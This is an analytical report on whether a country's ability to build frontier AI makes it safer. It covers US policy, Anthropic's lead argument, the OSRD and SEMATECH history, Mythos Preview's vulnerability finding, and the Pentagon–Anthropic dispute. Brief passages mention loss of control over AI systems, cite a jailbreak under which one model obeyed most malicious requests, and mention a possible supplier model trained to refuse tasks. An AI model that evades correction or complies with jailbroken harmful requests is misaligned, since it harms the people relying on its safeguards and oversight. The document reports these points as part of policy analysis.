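# National capacity to build frontier AI as a security asset: the argument, its critics and the record of earlier technologies

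## The claim that building frontier AI makes a country safer

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, together with the systems that developers build on them. Governments and AI companies, above all in the United States, argue that a country able to build such models at home is safer for it and gains a say in how everyone else uses them. Critics answer that the chase for a lead raises the danger, and that so does a lead without safeguards, meaning the technical and organisational measures that prevent accidents, misuse, theft and loss of control. (Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that is acting against their intentions.)

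### Definitions, and who builds frontier AI

National capacity is the chips, power, people, firms and know-how that let a country build frontier AI within its own jurisdiction. Countries have these in very different proportions. According to *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, China has world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but too few advanced chips and too little capital. Much of the policy debate therefore concerns compute, the hardware and electricity that developers need to train, study and run models. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the US Senate, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor in whether China catches up.

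Innovation policy covers public measures that change the rate or direction of technical progress, such as research funding, procurement, immigration rules, infrastructure and subsidies. Export controls on chips, by contrast, slow a rival and leave the pace at home roughly unchanged. Governments tend to pursue both in the name of "leadership", which makes it hard to tell which one they credit with making the country safer.

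A security asset leaves a country safer than it would be without the asset, even after accounting for rivals' responses and the risks the asset itself creates. A weapon may not meet this definition if it prompts a neighbouring country to buy the same weapon.

As of late 2026, the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead frontier AI development. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that each released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on one widely cited independent index. Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are some months behind. Anthropic counts China as the only other country with well-funded laboratories trying to build frontier AI.

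### The claim as American officials make it

US Vice President JD Vance made this case to foreign leaders in Paris on 11 February 2025 (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He opened by saying that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety. He promised that American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide and that American firms would build the most powerful systems at home, on chips designed and made in America. His security argument was about who holds the technology. He said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and that countries buying their cheap cameras and 5G equipment had given them access to their information infrastructure. He closed by comparing AI to a sabre that had belonged to Lafayette, dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones.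 He argued that the AI future would be won by power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety", though he added near the end that safety concerns do not all "go out the window".

The warning about cameras and 5G applies to any foreign supplier. If buying critical technology from a foreign power exposes the buyer, a country that runs its ministries on American models also takes on some exposure, which is an advantage for the seller. Vance's reply to this depends entirely on the supplier's character.

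The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) five months later, signed by the president's advisers on science, AI and national security. Its central premise is that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem", which includes chips, data centres, applications and customers as well as models, will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan therefore proposes selling the full set of American AI technology to any country willing to join an American-led alliance, on the grounds that a country that cannot buy it will turn to a rival, while denying advanced chips to adversaries. Its domestic innovation policies include faster permits and federal land for data centres, shared computing for academic researchers, grants for manufacturing technology, and training for electricians and engineers.

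The same premise appears on the government's web page *AI Action Plan*, but with "security benefits" in place of the plan's "military benefits". Whether a military benefit makes a country more secure depends on how others respond to it.

The plan also concedes several points that bear on its own argument. The White House says that today's bottleneck is slow adoption in large organisations, not a shortage of models. It acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a given output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence, and it proposes a research programme on the problem. It also describes the risks in American frontier models as a preview of what foreign adversaries will possess "in the near future". This is a good reason to test American models early, but it also implies that the American lead is short and useful mostly for the warning time it gives, which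 fits poorly with the plan's talk of unchallenged dominance.

The policy scholars McBride and Thierer (2025) make the boldest version of this claim outside government. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, they argue that American leadership does more for global AI safety than any treaty could. They reason that illiberal states would break their commitments and that nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need deep access to proprietary models, which no company or government would grant.

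### Anthropic's argument, step by step

The fullest statement of the case is the Anthropic paper, dated 14 May 2026. It contrasts two versions of the year 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so that a capability released in the United States in 2028 reaches China only in 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to set rules. In the other, Chinese models trail by a few months, Beijing has put them to work faster across its economy and armed forces, and cheap Chinese data centres serve much of the developing world. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

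1. The political systems in which developers build the most advanced AI shape the rules and norms for it, and those rules help determine whose security it protects.
2. The state whose developers reach a new capability first can use it before others have a defence.
3. In a neck-and-neck race, companies skimp on testing before release and governments hesitate to regulate.
4. Talks with China about AI safety go best when the United States has a large advantage in capabilities.
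5. A lead of 12 to 24 months is within reach if Washington stops chip smuggling, the use of American chips in foreign data centres, and illicit distillation (training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities).

Proponents conclude that the United States and its allies should build and keep a lead in frontier AI models, in their use at home and in their distribution abroad.

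The premise about political systems is the hardest to define precisely. Anthropic describes one way that building a model could help a country set norms for it, in which a strong lead attracts partners, the partners enlarge both the market and the coalition that writes the rules, and the coalition strengthens the lead. This could happen, but it depends on sales and alliances, which a country might also win with cheaper, less advanced products, as China does in the paper's own darker scenario.

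The claim that a country benefits from getting a new AI capability before its rivals has firmer support. Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and chain them into attacks without human help. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had developed this ability first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to attack American infrastructure. The paper also claims that a government can field a new AI capability in weeks. The White House seems to disagree, since it has complained about slow adoption. Both may be right about different tasks, because a hacking unit can run a new model almost at once, but an air force cannot reorganise around one that quickly.

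The evidence Anthropic cites on racing shows that Chinese safeguards are weaker than American ones, but not that a narrow gap between countries weakens safeguards. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. A wide gap between countries would also not relieve the pressure among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which released competing flagship models within ten days of one another.

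The premise about talks has the least support of the five. Anthropic states it without offering a precedent, and not all supporters of the claim accept it. If McBride and Thierer are right that authoritarian states never honour such agreements, a large lead replaces negotiation rather than improving it.

The paper recommends tightening controls on chips, deterring distillation and promoting American AI abroad. These measures mostly aim to hold a rival back and sell more American AI, and only slightly to speed up innovation at home. The argument also depends heavily on which scenarios the paper compares. A wide democratic lead looks very good beside near-parity with an authoritarian state, but the paper does not work through a wide lead with poor safeguards, or a world in which both powers slow down by agreement.

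Anthropic has a commercial stake in this argument, which is a reason to check the premises but not evidence that they are false. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet, accused the company of using export controls to justify broader rules that would entrench its own position.

### Power, norms and safer AI are separate claims

Proponents usually present the case as one claim. It contains at least three, and each could be true while the others are false.

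One argument is that the capacity to build frontier AI gives a state strategic power through better cyber operations, faster weapons research and a hold over countries that need its chips or models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the scale he has in mind to ChinaTalk as a new country of ten million people, all polymaths of Nobel standard. This kind of power does not require other countries to follow the state's lead. For example, a state could keep its best cyber model secret and gain a great deal from it without changing any other country's norms.

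Another argument is that the capacity to build frontier AI gives a country influence over how the world builds and uses AI. But a country can have such influence without a technological lead. McBride and Thierer themselves describe the European Union exporting its digital regulations worldwide while American industry drives most of the innovation.

The remaining claim is that AI itself becomes safer when the right country leads, with fewer accidents, less misuse and a lower chance of loss of control. This does not follow from the other two claims, because a government may hold enormous power through systems that its own engineers cannot reliably control. Incidents during testing at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 made that worry concrete. A lead could improve safety by giving developers more time. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes Amodei's view that democratic countries can slow development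 to let safeguards catch up, but only by as much as their lead over China allows. Developers would then have to use that time for safety work. President Trump, who argues in the same article that "whoever wins AI wins", wants to keep the lead and opposes slowing down.

Vance made the claims about power and norms and mostly set safety aside. The Action Plan is similar but adds some safety research, because unpredictable systems are hard to use. Anthropic makes all three claims, so a good argument for one can make the others seem more credible.

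It also helps to consider AI leadership separately from deregulation, although Vance linked the two in a single speech. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in compute and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 per cent. If this rough estimate is even close to correct, a government can seek both AI leadership and safeguards.

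### A test for national capacity

National capacity to build frontier AI meets the definition of a security asset only if four conditions hold. The state must be able to use the capacity, it must last, and it must influence what others do. It must also add at least as much to security as rivals' responses and the hazards of the AI systems take away.

The first objection is that a government cannot necessarily use the AI its country's firms build. Critics say that private companies own the models, and that slow adoption and unpredictable behaviour keep the state from using them where the stakes are highest. PYMNTS reports, for instance, that OpenAI offers its most capable security model only to customers it has approved. The White House wants agreements with cloud providers that would give the armed forces priority access to computing in an emergency, which suggests that they cannot yet count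 on that access.

Capacity also has to last long enough to serve its purpose. A few months may be enough to patch browsers and banks' software, but would hardly be enough to establish an international order. The legal scholar Abiri (2025) objects in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that AI capabilities spread like other software, so the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

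The argument is that a country that builds frontier AI can change what others do or can do. Attackers find that it has fixed the vulnerabilities they would have used, customers accept its terms, and rivals agree to negotiate. The availability of substitutes counts against this argument. According to figures that Kumari cites, Chinese open models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run, made up 41 per cent of downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2025.

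The last condition is that the gains outweigh the drawbacks, which depends on what the alternative is. For the United States, proponents usually compare an American lead with a Chinese one. For most countries, the realistic alternative is to buy access from someone else. Abiri argues that when every country removes safeguards to get ahead, all of them become more vulnerable. He accepts that AI poses real national security problems but objects to using the race to justify deregulation, so his objection applies most strongly to a lead gained by removing safeguards.

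## Whether public innovation policy produces a technological lead and national power

Governments usually build national capacity through innovation policy. Such a policy improves a country's security only if public money produces research or equipment that the country would otherwise lack, and the resulting technology makes the country more powerful. Economists have measured the first effect with some care, while political scientists still argue about the second.

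Economists call the first effect additionality, meaning whatever would not have happened without the policy. Suppose a government spends S on research. Firms spend P₁ of their own money with the policy in place, and would have spent P₀ without it. The policy then adds S + (P₁ − P₀) to total research spending. Public money is said to crowd in private spending if it leads firms to spend more of their own, and to crowd it out if they spend less in response. Nobody can observe P₀, so each study below depends on the quality of its estimate.

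### What public research money added

Defence spending is useful for studying additionality because military budgets rise and fall for reasons that have little to do with the prospects of any one industry. Simply comparing industries that receive more and less public money would mislead, since governments may fund industries that are already booming or prop up those in decline. To isolate the effect of funding, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, predict how much defence research money an industry should receive and use changes in that prediction in place of actual funding. Their data cover industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and individual firms in France.

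"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" finds that government-funded research crowds in private research. In the 2019 working-paper version, a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led to about 4.3 per cent more privately funded research in the same industry, and the added private research raised productivity. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries. That is good for the world economy, but a government that wants a lead may see some of the benefit go to a rival. The estimate is an average over industries in which public money was a substantial part of the total, so it may not hold for AI.

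The largest experiment in mission research, which a government directs at a practical goal, took place during the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) spent more than $9 billion in 2022 prices on work including radar, penicillin, rockets and the early stages of the atomic bomb. At the height of the war, the US government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war or in recent years.

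In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected the records of all 2,254 OSRD contracts and matched the resulting inventions to US patents. They grouped patents into clusters, each combining one county with one field of technology, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where the wartime radar laboratory stood. For each cluster, they calculated the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded and tracked patenting from 1930 to 1970.

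Before 1940, clusters that later received heavy funding from the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) grew no faster than the others. After a wartime spike and a short slump, they grew faster. Clusters with twice the OSRD share had 20 per cent more patenting by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. By then, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD funding. Continued federal spending helped, but neither it nor the original contractors explain the result. New firms appeared, others moved in, and inventors in these places increasingly built on one another's work.

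Gross and Sampat also come closest to measuring a national lead. After the war, patenting in the fields that OSRD had funded most grew over 50 per cent more in the United States than in Britain and France. This comparison accounts for general differences between the countries, including the war's damage to European economies, but not for damage that fell especially hard on electronics or nuclear research.

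Another limit is that OSRD did not award contracts at random, although it chose projects for their military use with little regard for civilian demand after the war. Some of the growth in favoured clusters may also have come at the expense of others, so the local estimates show a widening gap between places and cannot simply be added up to a national total. Gross and Sampat doubt that the results carry over to the present, when the innovation system is larger and more global and knowledge may travel more easily.

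SEMATECH is the closer precedent for AI, because it supported an industry that already spent heavily on its own research. Fourteen American semiconductor firms founded the research consortium in 1987, after Japanese producers had taken much of the world market and the Department of Defense had begun to worry about relying on foreign chips. The firms paid about half of its annual budget of roughly $200 million, and the Department of Defense paid most of the rest.

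*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) tested two accounts of what the SEMATECH consortium did. On the "commitment" account, SEMATECH got firms to pay for research that benefits the whole industry and that each would rather leave to the others. Members' R&D spending should then rise, and a subsidy makes sense. On the "sharing" account, SEMATECH kept members from duplicating each other's research, so their spending should fall, and they had enough reason to form the consortium without a subsidy.

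They express the sharing account in an equation for the effective research of firm i:

REᵢ = RIᵢ + (1 + λ)θᵢRS

RIᵢ is what the firm spends on its own research, RS is the sum of all members' contributions, λ is the rate at which the government matches those contributions, and θᵢ is how useful a dollar of consortium research is to the firm compared with a dollar of its own. If 14 identical members each contribute 1 per cent of sales and the government matches them dollar for dollar, each firm receives consortium research worth 28θ per cent of its sales. It can then cut its total spending, including its contribution, by (28θ − 1) per cent of sales and still have as much effective research as before.

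Irwin and Klenow studied 71 American semiconductor firms between 1970 and 1993, six of them founding members of Sematech. They compared members with non-members, allowing for each firm's usual research spending, its age and the state of the industry in each year. Membership lowered a firm's research spending by 1 to 1.8 per cent of sales. For 1991 this comes to about $300 million, or 9 per cent of the research spending of all the firms in the sample. Roughly $100 million of public money offset part of this reduction, so total spending on research fell by about $200 million.

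That is crowding out in the accounting sense, but it was not necessarily a waste. A fall of 1.4 per cent of sales implies a θ of about 0.09, meaning that a consortium dollar was worth only nine cents of a firm's own research. With fourteen firms sharing the results and the government doubling the money, members still gained. The case for the subsidy is weaker, however. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would do without Department of Defense money after fiscal year 1997, which suggests that members valued it enough to pay for it themselves, although both sides had reportedly expected this from the start.

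The $300 million estimate is less secure than it sounds. Firms chose whether to join, and comparing members with non-members cannot show how SEMATECH affected the non-members. *SEMATECH Revisited*, a chapter in a volume from the US National Academies, describes the effect as small and only marginally significant. The effect is small relative to sales, but "marginally" seems harsh, since the main estimates are more than two and a half times their standard errors. Irwin and Klenow found little evidence either way on whether SEMATECH revived the American chip industry, the question that interested Washington most. Members' profits rose relative to those of other firms, but the productivity figures were too erratic to show anything. The revival also coincided with a falling dollar, a trade agreement with Japan and a shift in demand from memory chips to microprocessors.

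The US wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development paid for work that hardly anyone would have done in peacetime, and the effects lasted for decades. SEMATECH, the US semiconductor consortium, subsidised firms that already spent about a tenth of their sales on research, which saved them money. Frontier AI today looks much more like the SEMATECH case.

### Leading sectors and the spread of technology

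If public funding does give a country the lead in a new technology, the traditional view is that power follows. Under the leading-sector theory, which IMF (2024) credits historians such as Paul Kennedy with popularising, states rise by being first in the industries that a technological breakthrough creates. A near-monopoly in these industries brings high profits and fast growth, which pay for military strength. A government that believes this will fund the most advanced firms and try to stop their knowledge from leaking abroad.

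The political scientist Jeffrey Ding began with the same assumption. He said on a 2025 podcast from the think tank ECIPE that he had looked to earlier industrial revolutions for lessons about rivalry in AI, and that the evidence kept conflicting with the standard account. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that power goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy. Such a technology, like electricity, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and combines well with other inventions. Its spread, which economists call diffusion, takes decades, and *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review for the Foundation for American Innovation, compares the process to a marathon instead of a sprint. Diffusion depends on what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the schools, courses and professional bodies that train large numbers of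 competent engineers.

Ding's argument rests mainly on three historical episodes. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) discuss them in some detail in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable of reviews with a reply by Ding.

Ding attributes Britain's rise in the First Industrial Revolution mainly to the spread of machinery across many trades, whereas the usual account credits cotton textiles and steam. Associations and mechanics' institutes produced many practical engineers and put them in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs.

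In the late nineteenth century Germany had the better chemists and led the world chemical industry, but the United States became the productivity leader, contrary to what leading-sector theory would suggest. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers adopted in one industry after another. American firms also used basic chemical processes on a larger scale, even though Germany had made the famous discoveries.

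By the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and were strong in semiconductors, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. It never did. Computers spread faster and further through the American economy than through Japan's, especially in services, and American productivity surged in the 1990s. The fear that led to SEMATECH was about Japan's strength in a leading sector. If Ding is right, that strength mattered less than how widely each country adopted computers across its economy.

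The Japanese case has also drawn the most direct reply, from David Kang, a scholar of East Asia. He argues that Japan was never likely to catch up because it had too few people, and that its governments then failed to carry out needed economic reforms. Kang puts Japan's population at about a third of America's. Ding puts it at about half and points out that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached around 85 per cent of the American level and its total output 71 per cent. These figures show that Japan was a real challenger. Still, Kang has a point about the inference, because thirty years of stagnation may have several causes, and slow adoption of computers is only one candidate.

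Etel Solingen and Xinyue Wei object that Ding does not say in advance which kinds of training institution will work, so he risks calling them effective because the technology spread. Ding concedes that he does not specify the details, but says that these institutions have continued to widen the pool of engineers even as their form has changed from evening lectures to computer science degrees. He also tests the idea on computerisation across a broader group of countries, which helps, though the great-power cases remain few.

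Daniel Drezner, a scholar of international politics, finds Ding's history persuasive but thinks it yields little useful advice. He argues that nobody can be sure beforehand which technology will turn out to be general-purpose, and that few politicians will wait decades for the effects. Ding replies that researchers can spot likely candidates from the range of patents that mention a technology, and that his theory at least tells governments what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

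Despite these objections, Germany and Japan remain a problem for the simple leading-sector view. But Ding's book is about economic leadership and cannot establish whether that leadership makes a state safer. A secret weapon or a new way of breaking into computers can affect security within weeks, before it has any effect on productivity.

The two theories imply different policies for AI. A government following the leading-sector theory would support the firms at the frontier and guard their secrets. One following the diffusion theory would care more about whether hospitals, small manufacturers and ministries have people who can apply the models, and less about who supplies them, as long as the supplier does not cut off access. Ding thinks that the United States is well placed to spread AI through its economy because AI and software skills are more widespread there than in China, and that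 American policymakers worry too much about leaks. The White House's complaint about slow adoption fits his account better than its talk of dominance does.

AI could also break the historical pattern. Solingen and Wei ask whether it differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers quickly and might drive its own spread. If AI systems can do the engineering that adoption requires, a country will need fewer trained people to use them, and having the best model will matter more. The history of the steam engine and the computer provides no evidence on whether this will happen.

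### Public money beside private AI spending

Private money plays a much larger role in AI than it did in wartime radar. The US government spent roughly $3 billion a year on civilian AI research in the mid-2020s. After their first-quarter results in 2026, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion in capital spending for the year, or nearly $2 billion a day (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

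| Public programme | Public money | Private spending for comparison | Public as a share of private |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH, one year | $0.1 billion | $3.2 billion of research by the sampled chip firms, 1991 | 3% |
| Federal civilian AI research, one year | about $3 billion | $725 billion of capital spending by four firms, 2026 | 0.4% |
| OSRD, whole war (2022 prices) | $9 billion | the same $725 billion | 1.2% |
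| New technology directorate and regional hubs under the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act | $30 billion | the same $725 billion | 4% |

At the 2026 rate, the four companies take about five days to spend the equivalent of OSRD's total wartime outlay. To match SEMATECH's 3 per cent, the government would have to contribute over $20 billion a year.

The comparison is rough and exaggerates the gap. The private figure is capital spending rather than research spending, and it covers buildings and chips, some of them abroad, that also run ordinary cloud services and advertising. The federal figure leaves out defence. But even if only a tenth of the private money went to developing frontier AI, that tenth would be more than twenty times the federal research budget.

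The defence estimate cannot reliably predict how much private AI investment a small increase in public spending would bring in. The extra private money per public dollar equals the percentage response multiplied by the ratio of private to public spending. With a response of 0.43 and twice as much private money as public, each public dollar brings in 86 cents. With the AI figures, the ratio is about 240, so the same formula gives over $100 of private investment per public dollar. That result is not credible, because the companies are building for customers they expect, and P₀, what they would spend without any help, is already enormous.

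A general subsidy for frontier models or data centres would therefore probably add little, because the companies would use the money to build much of what they had already planned. A public programme can still matter if it removes an obstacle that money alone does not, or pays for something the companies have little reason to provide.

### Levers that can still bind

Talent is the clearest case of public policy adding something that companies cannot. Even in wartime, OSRD was shorter of researchers than of money. Its central laboratories drew scientists from all over the country, and some stayed and helped build the clusters that Gross and Sampat found decades later. AI companies can outbid one another for people already in the country, but only the government can issue visas. Admitting a researcher who would otherwise have worked abroad is strictly additional, because the country gains work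 it would not have had. On Ding's argument, the benefit extends beyond a few stars, because the spread of AI depends on thousands of ordinary engineers. Some of those admitted will later go home and take what they know with them, but turning them away loses their work immediately.

Electricity is similar in that a company with money can order turbines or pay for a power station, but it needs the state's consent to connect a data centre to the grid or build on federal land. Where permits are the main cause of delay, deciding faster costs the government little and allows private money to be spent sooner. Such a reform can be judged by how many months sooner the power arrives. If the delay comes from a shortage of transformers or skilled workers, quicker permits will mostly lengthen the queue for those. Where skilled workers are scarce, the White House's plan to train electricians makes more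 sense than another subsidy for chips.

The effect of procurement depends on what the government asks for. OSRD funded laboratories, but it also brought researchers, manufacturers and military users together, and Gross and Sampat suspect that this combination is one reason the effects lasted. A defence ministry that buys the same chatbot as everyone else adds little to demand in a market of this size. If it pays for a system that can work on an isolated military network, or one whose failures its officers can predict, it may get something that commercial customers would not have paid for. Government buying can also build the state's own skills in using AI, which are central to the diffusion theory.

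The remaining policy option is public computing for universities, where small sums can have a large effect. A billion dollars is about 0.14 per cent of the four companies' planned spending and would not change who has the best model, but it could determine which questions academics with almost no access to advanced chips are able to study. The economic reason for public funding comes from the commitment account of SEMATECH. Some research, including much safety research, benefits everyone in the field, so no single company wants to pay for all of it.

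Research that benefits everyone in the field also benefits foreign competitors, and SEMATECH faced a similar problem at home. It initially licensed its results only to members for two years, and barred equipment makers from selling machines developed with its help to non-members for one year. Non-members and the equipment makers objected fiercely, and SEMATECH dropped both rules.

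## First access to new capabilities for defence

Knowledge can protect the country that has it first, even if it eventually reaches rivals. When a new AI model finds software flaws that earlier tools missed, the software's maintainers can fix them before attackers have an equally good model. This is the most direct way national capacity could improve security.

### From a flaw to a repair on every machine

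Finding a flaw protects nobody until the repair is running on the machines that need it. That takes five steps:

1. Someone finds the flaw. A more capable model helps most here, because it can read far more code than human reviewers have time for.
2. An engineer confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is. False alarms take time too, so a flood of reports can overwhelm a small team of volunteers.
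3. The software's makers write a repair and check that it breaks nothing else.
4. They release the repair to users.
5. Everyone who runs the software installs it. Browsers and phones mostly update themselves, but hospitals and factories often run old software for years.

Suppose attackers get an equally good model L months after the defenders do. The defenders need F months to find and confirm a flaw, and R months to write and release the repair. A machine whose owner takes I months to install the repair is safe if F + R + I is less than L. If the lead is six months, and defenders need one month to find the flaw and one to repair it, a browser that updates itself within two weeks is safe with three and a half months to spare. A hospital scanner that gets the repair ten months after release is exposed for six months.

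The formula overstates the defenders' advantage in one respect. Attackers can compare the old version of a program with the repaired one to find the flaw, so each release can also help them attack machines that still run the old version. A country with an excellent model may leave its hospitals worse off for a while if they are slow to install repairs.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic ran the limited release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners besides Anthropic were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. All eleven launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, though people everywhere use their products.

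The clearest results come from the Firefox browser. Its maker, Mozilla, first scanned the code with Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. It then tried an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, released in April. The security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes Mozilla's account in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* and calls the number extraordinary. Mozilla may have searched more thoroughly the second time, so the increase may not be due to the new model alone.

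Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, concluded that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). He could well be right about Firefox. Mozilla controls the code, employs the engineers who fix it and can send updates straight to users, so all five steps are short.

It is harder to tell how far this extends to other software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that it was admitting about 150 more organisations. But that figure counts flaws found, and it comes from the company that sells the model. Mozilla's smaller figure is better evidence of security gained, because it counts repairs that users could install.

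Those repairs protect anyone who installs them. A Chinese bank running Firefox 150 is as safe from the 271 flaws as an American one, so Glasswing made Americans safer without giving the United States much of an advantage over China. Having the developer at home did give the United States some assurance that defenders would get the model before hostile hackers did. But that assurance depended on Anthropic, which chose the partners two months before President Trump told officials to design a framework for selecting partners.

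### Early access for the government

That instruction came in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity*, a law firm's analysis published by Mondaq, says that Mythos and an OpenAI model built for cyber work changed the administration's approach to AI.

Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic espionage, decides which models are capable enough at cyber operations to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners with officials. The Treasury is to form a clearinghouse with industry to confirm flaws and decide which repairs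 are most urgent. Homeland Security officials are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, which is sensible because small organisations tend to fall behind on installation.

Developers can decline all of this. The order rules out any reading that would create a compulsory licence or approval for new models, and Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order gives no specifics on safety testing. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had already joined a separate voluntary testing programme at the Commerce Department, so voluntary participation may be enough for now. Early access for the government could also shorten defenders' lead. If a developer finishes a model and then waits 30 days before giving it to browser makers and banks, they have a month less to find and repair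 flaws.

The government also has stronger powers, which can hinder defenders. In notices collected on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic announced that Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, had become unavailable. It later announced the end of export controls on the model and, with the government's approval, restored access for a set of American organisations. Export controls are normally aimed at foreigners, but these seem to have cut off American defenders as well.

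On 5 June, three days after the executive order, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on the government's use of AI in defence and intelligence. He directed agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers and to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to their own staff. They must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, but they may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it. The waivers suggest that officials expect to need some of these companies despite the violations.

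### The dispute over terms of use

By then the government was in court with one such supplier, Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

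On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem hard to justify at once. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk.

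The department relied on two statutes, and the courts reached different conclusions about them. On 27 August the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and that the designation violated the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", so the department did not have to show hostile intent. The majority wrote that the question depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors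 from using it in Pentagon work, but does not bar it from the rest of the government.

The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

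In one sense the Pentagon already controlled Claude, because Anthropic could not see how the department used the model and could not technically enforce the two bans, which existed only in the contract. The appeals judges worried instead that Anthropic might deliver a model already trained to refuse tasks. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Changing suppliers therefore changes which company shapes the model, and only a government that trains its own can avoid the problem.

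The dispute also showed how much the government wanted Anthropic's models. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". After declaring the company a risk, his department kept negotiating a contract with it, and in August the government was still discussing work with Mythos. Excluding Anthropic punished the company and also deprived the armed forces of a model they valued.

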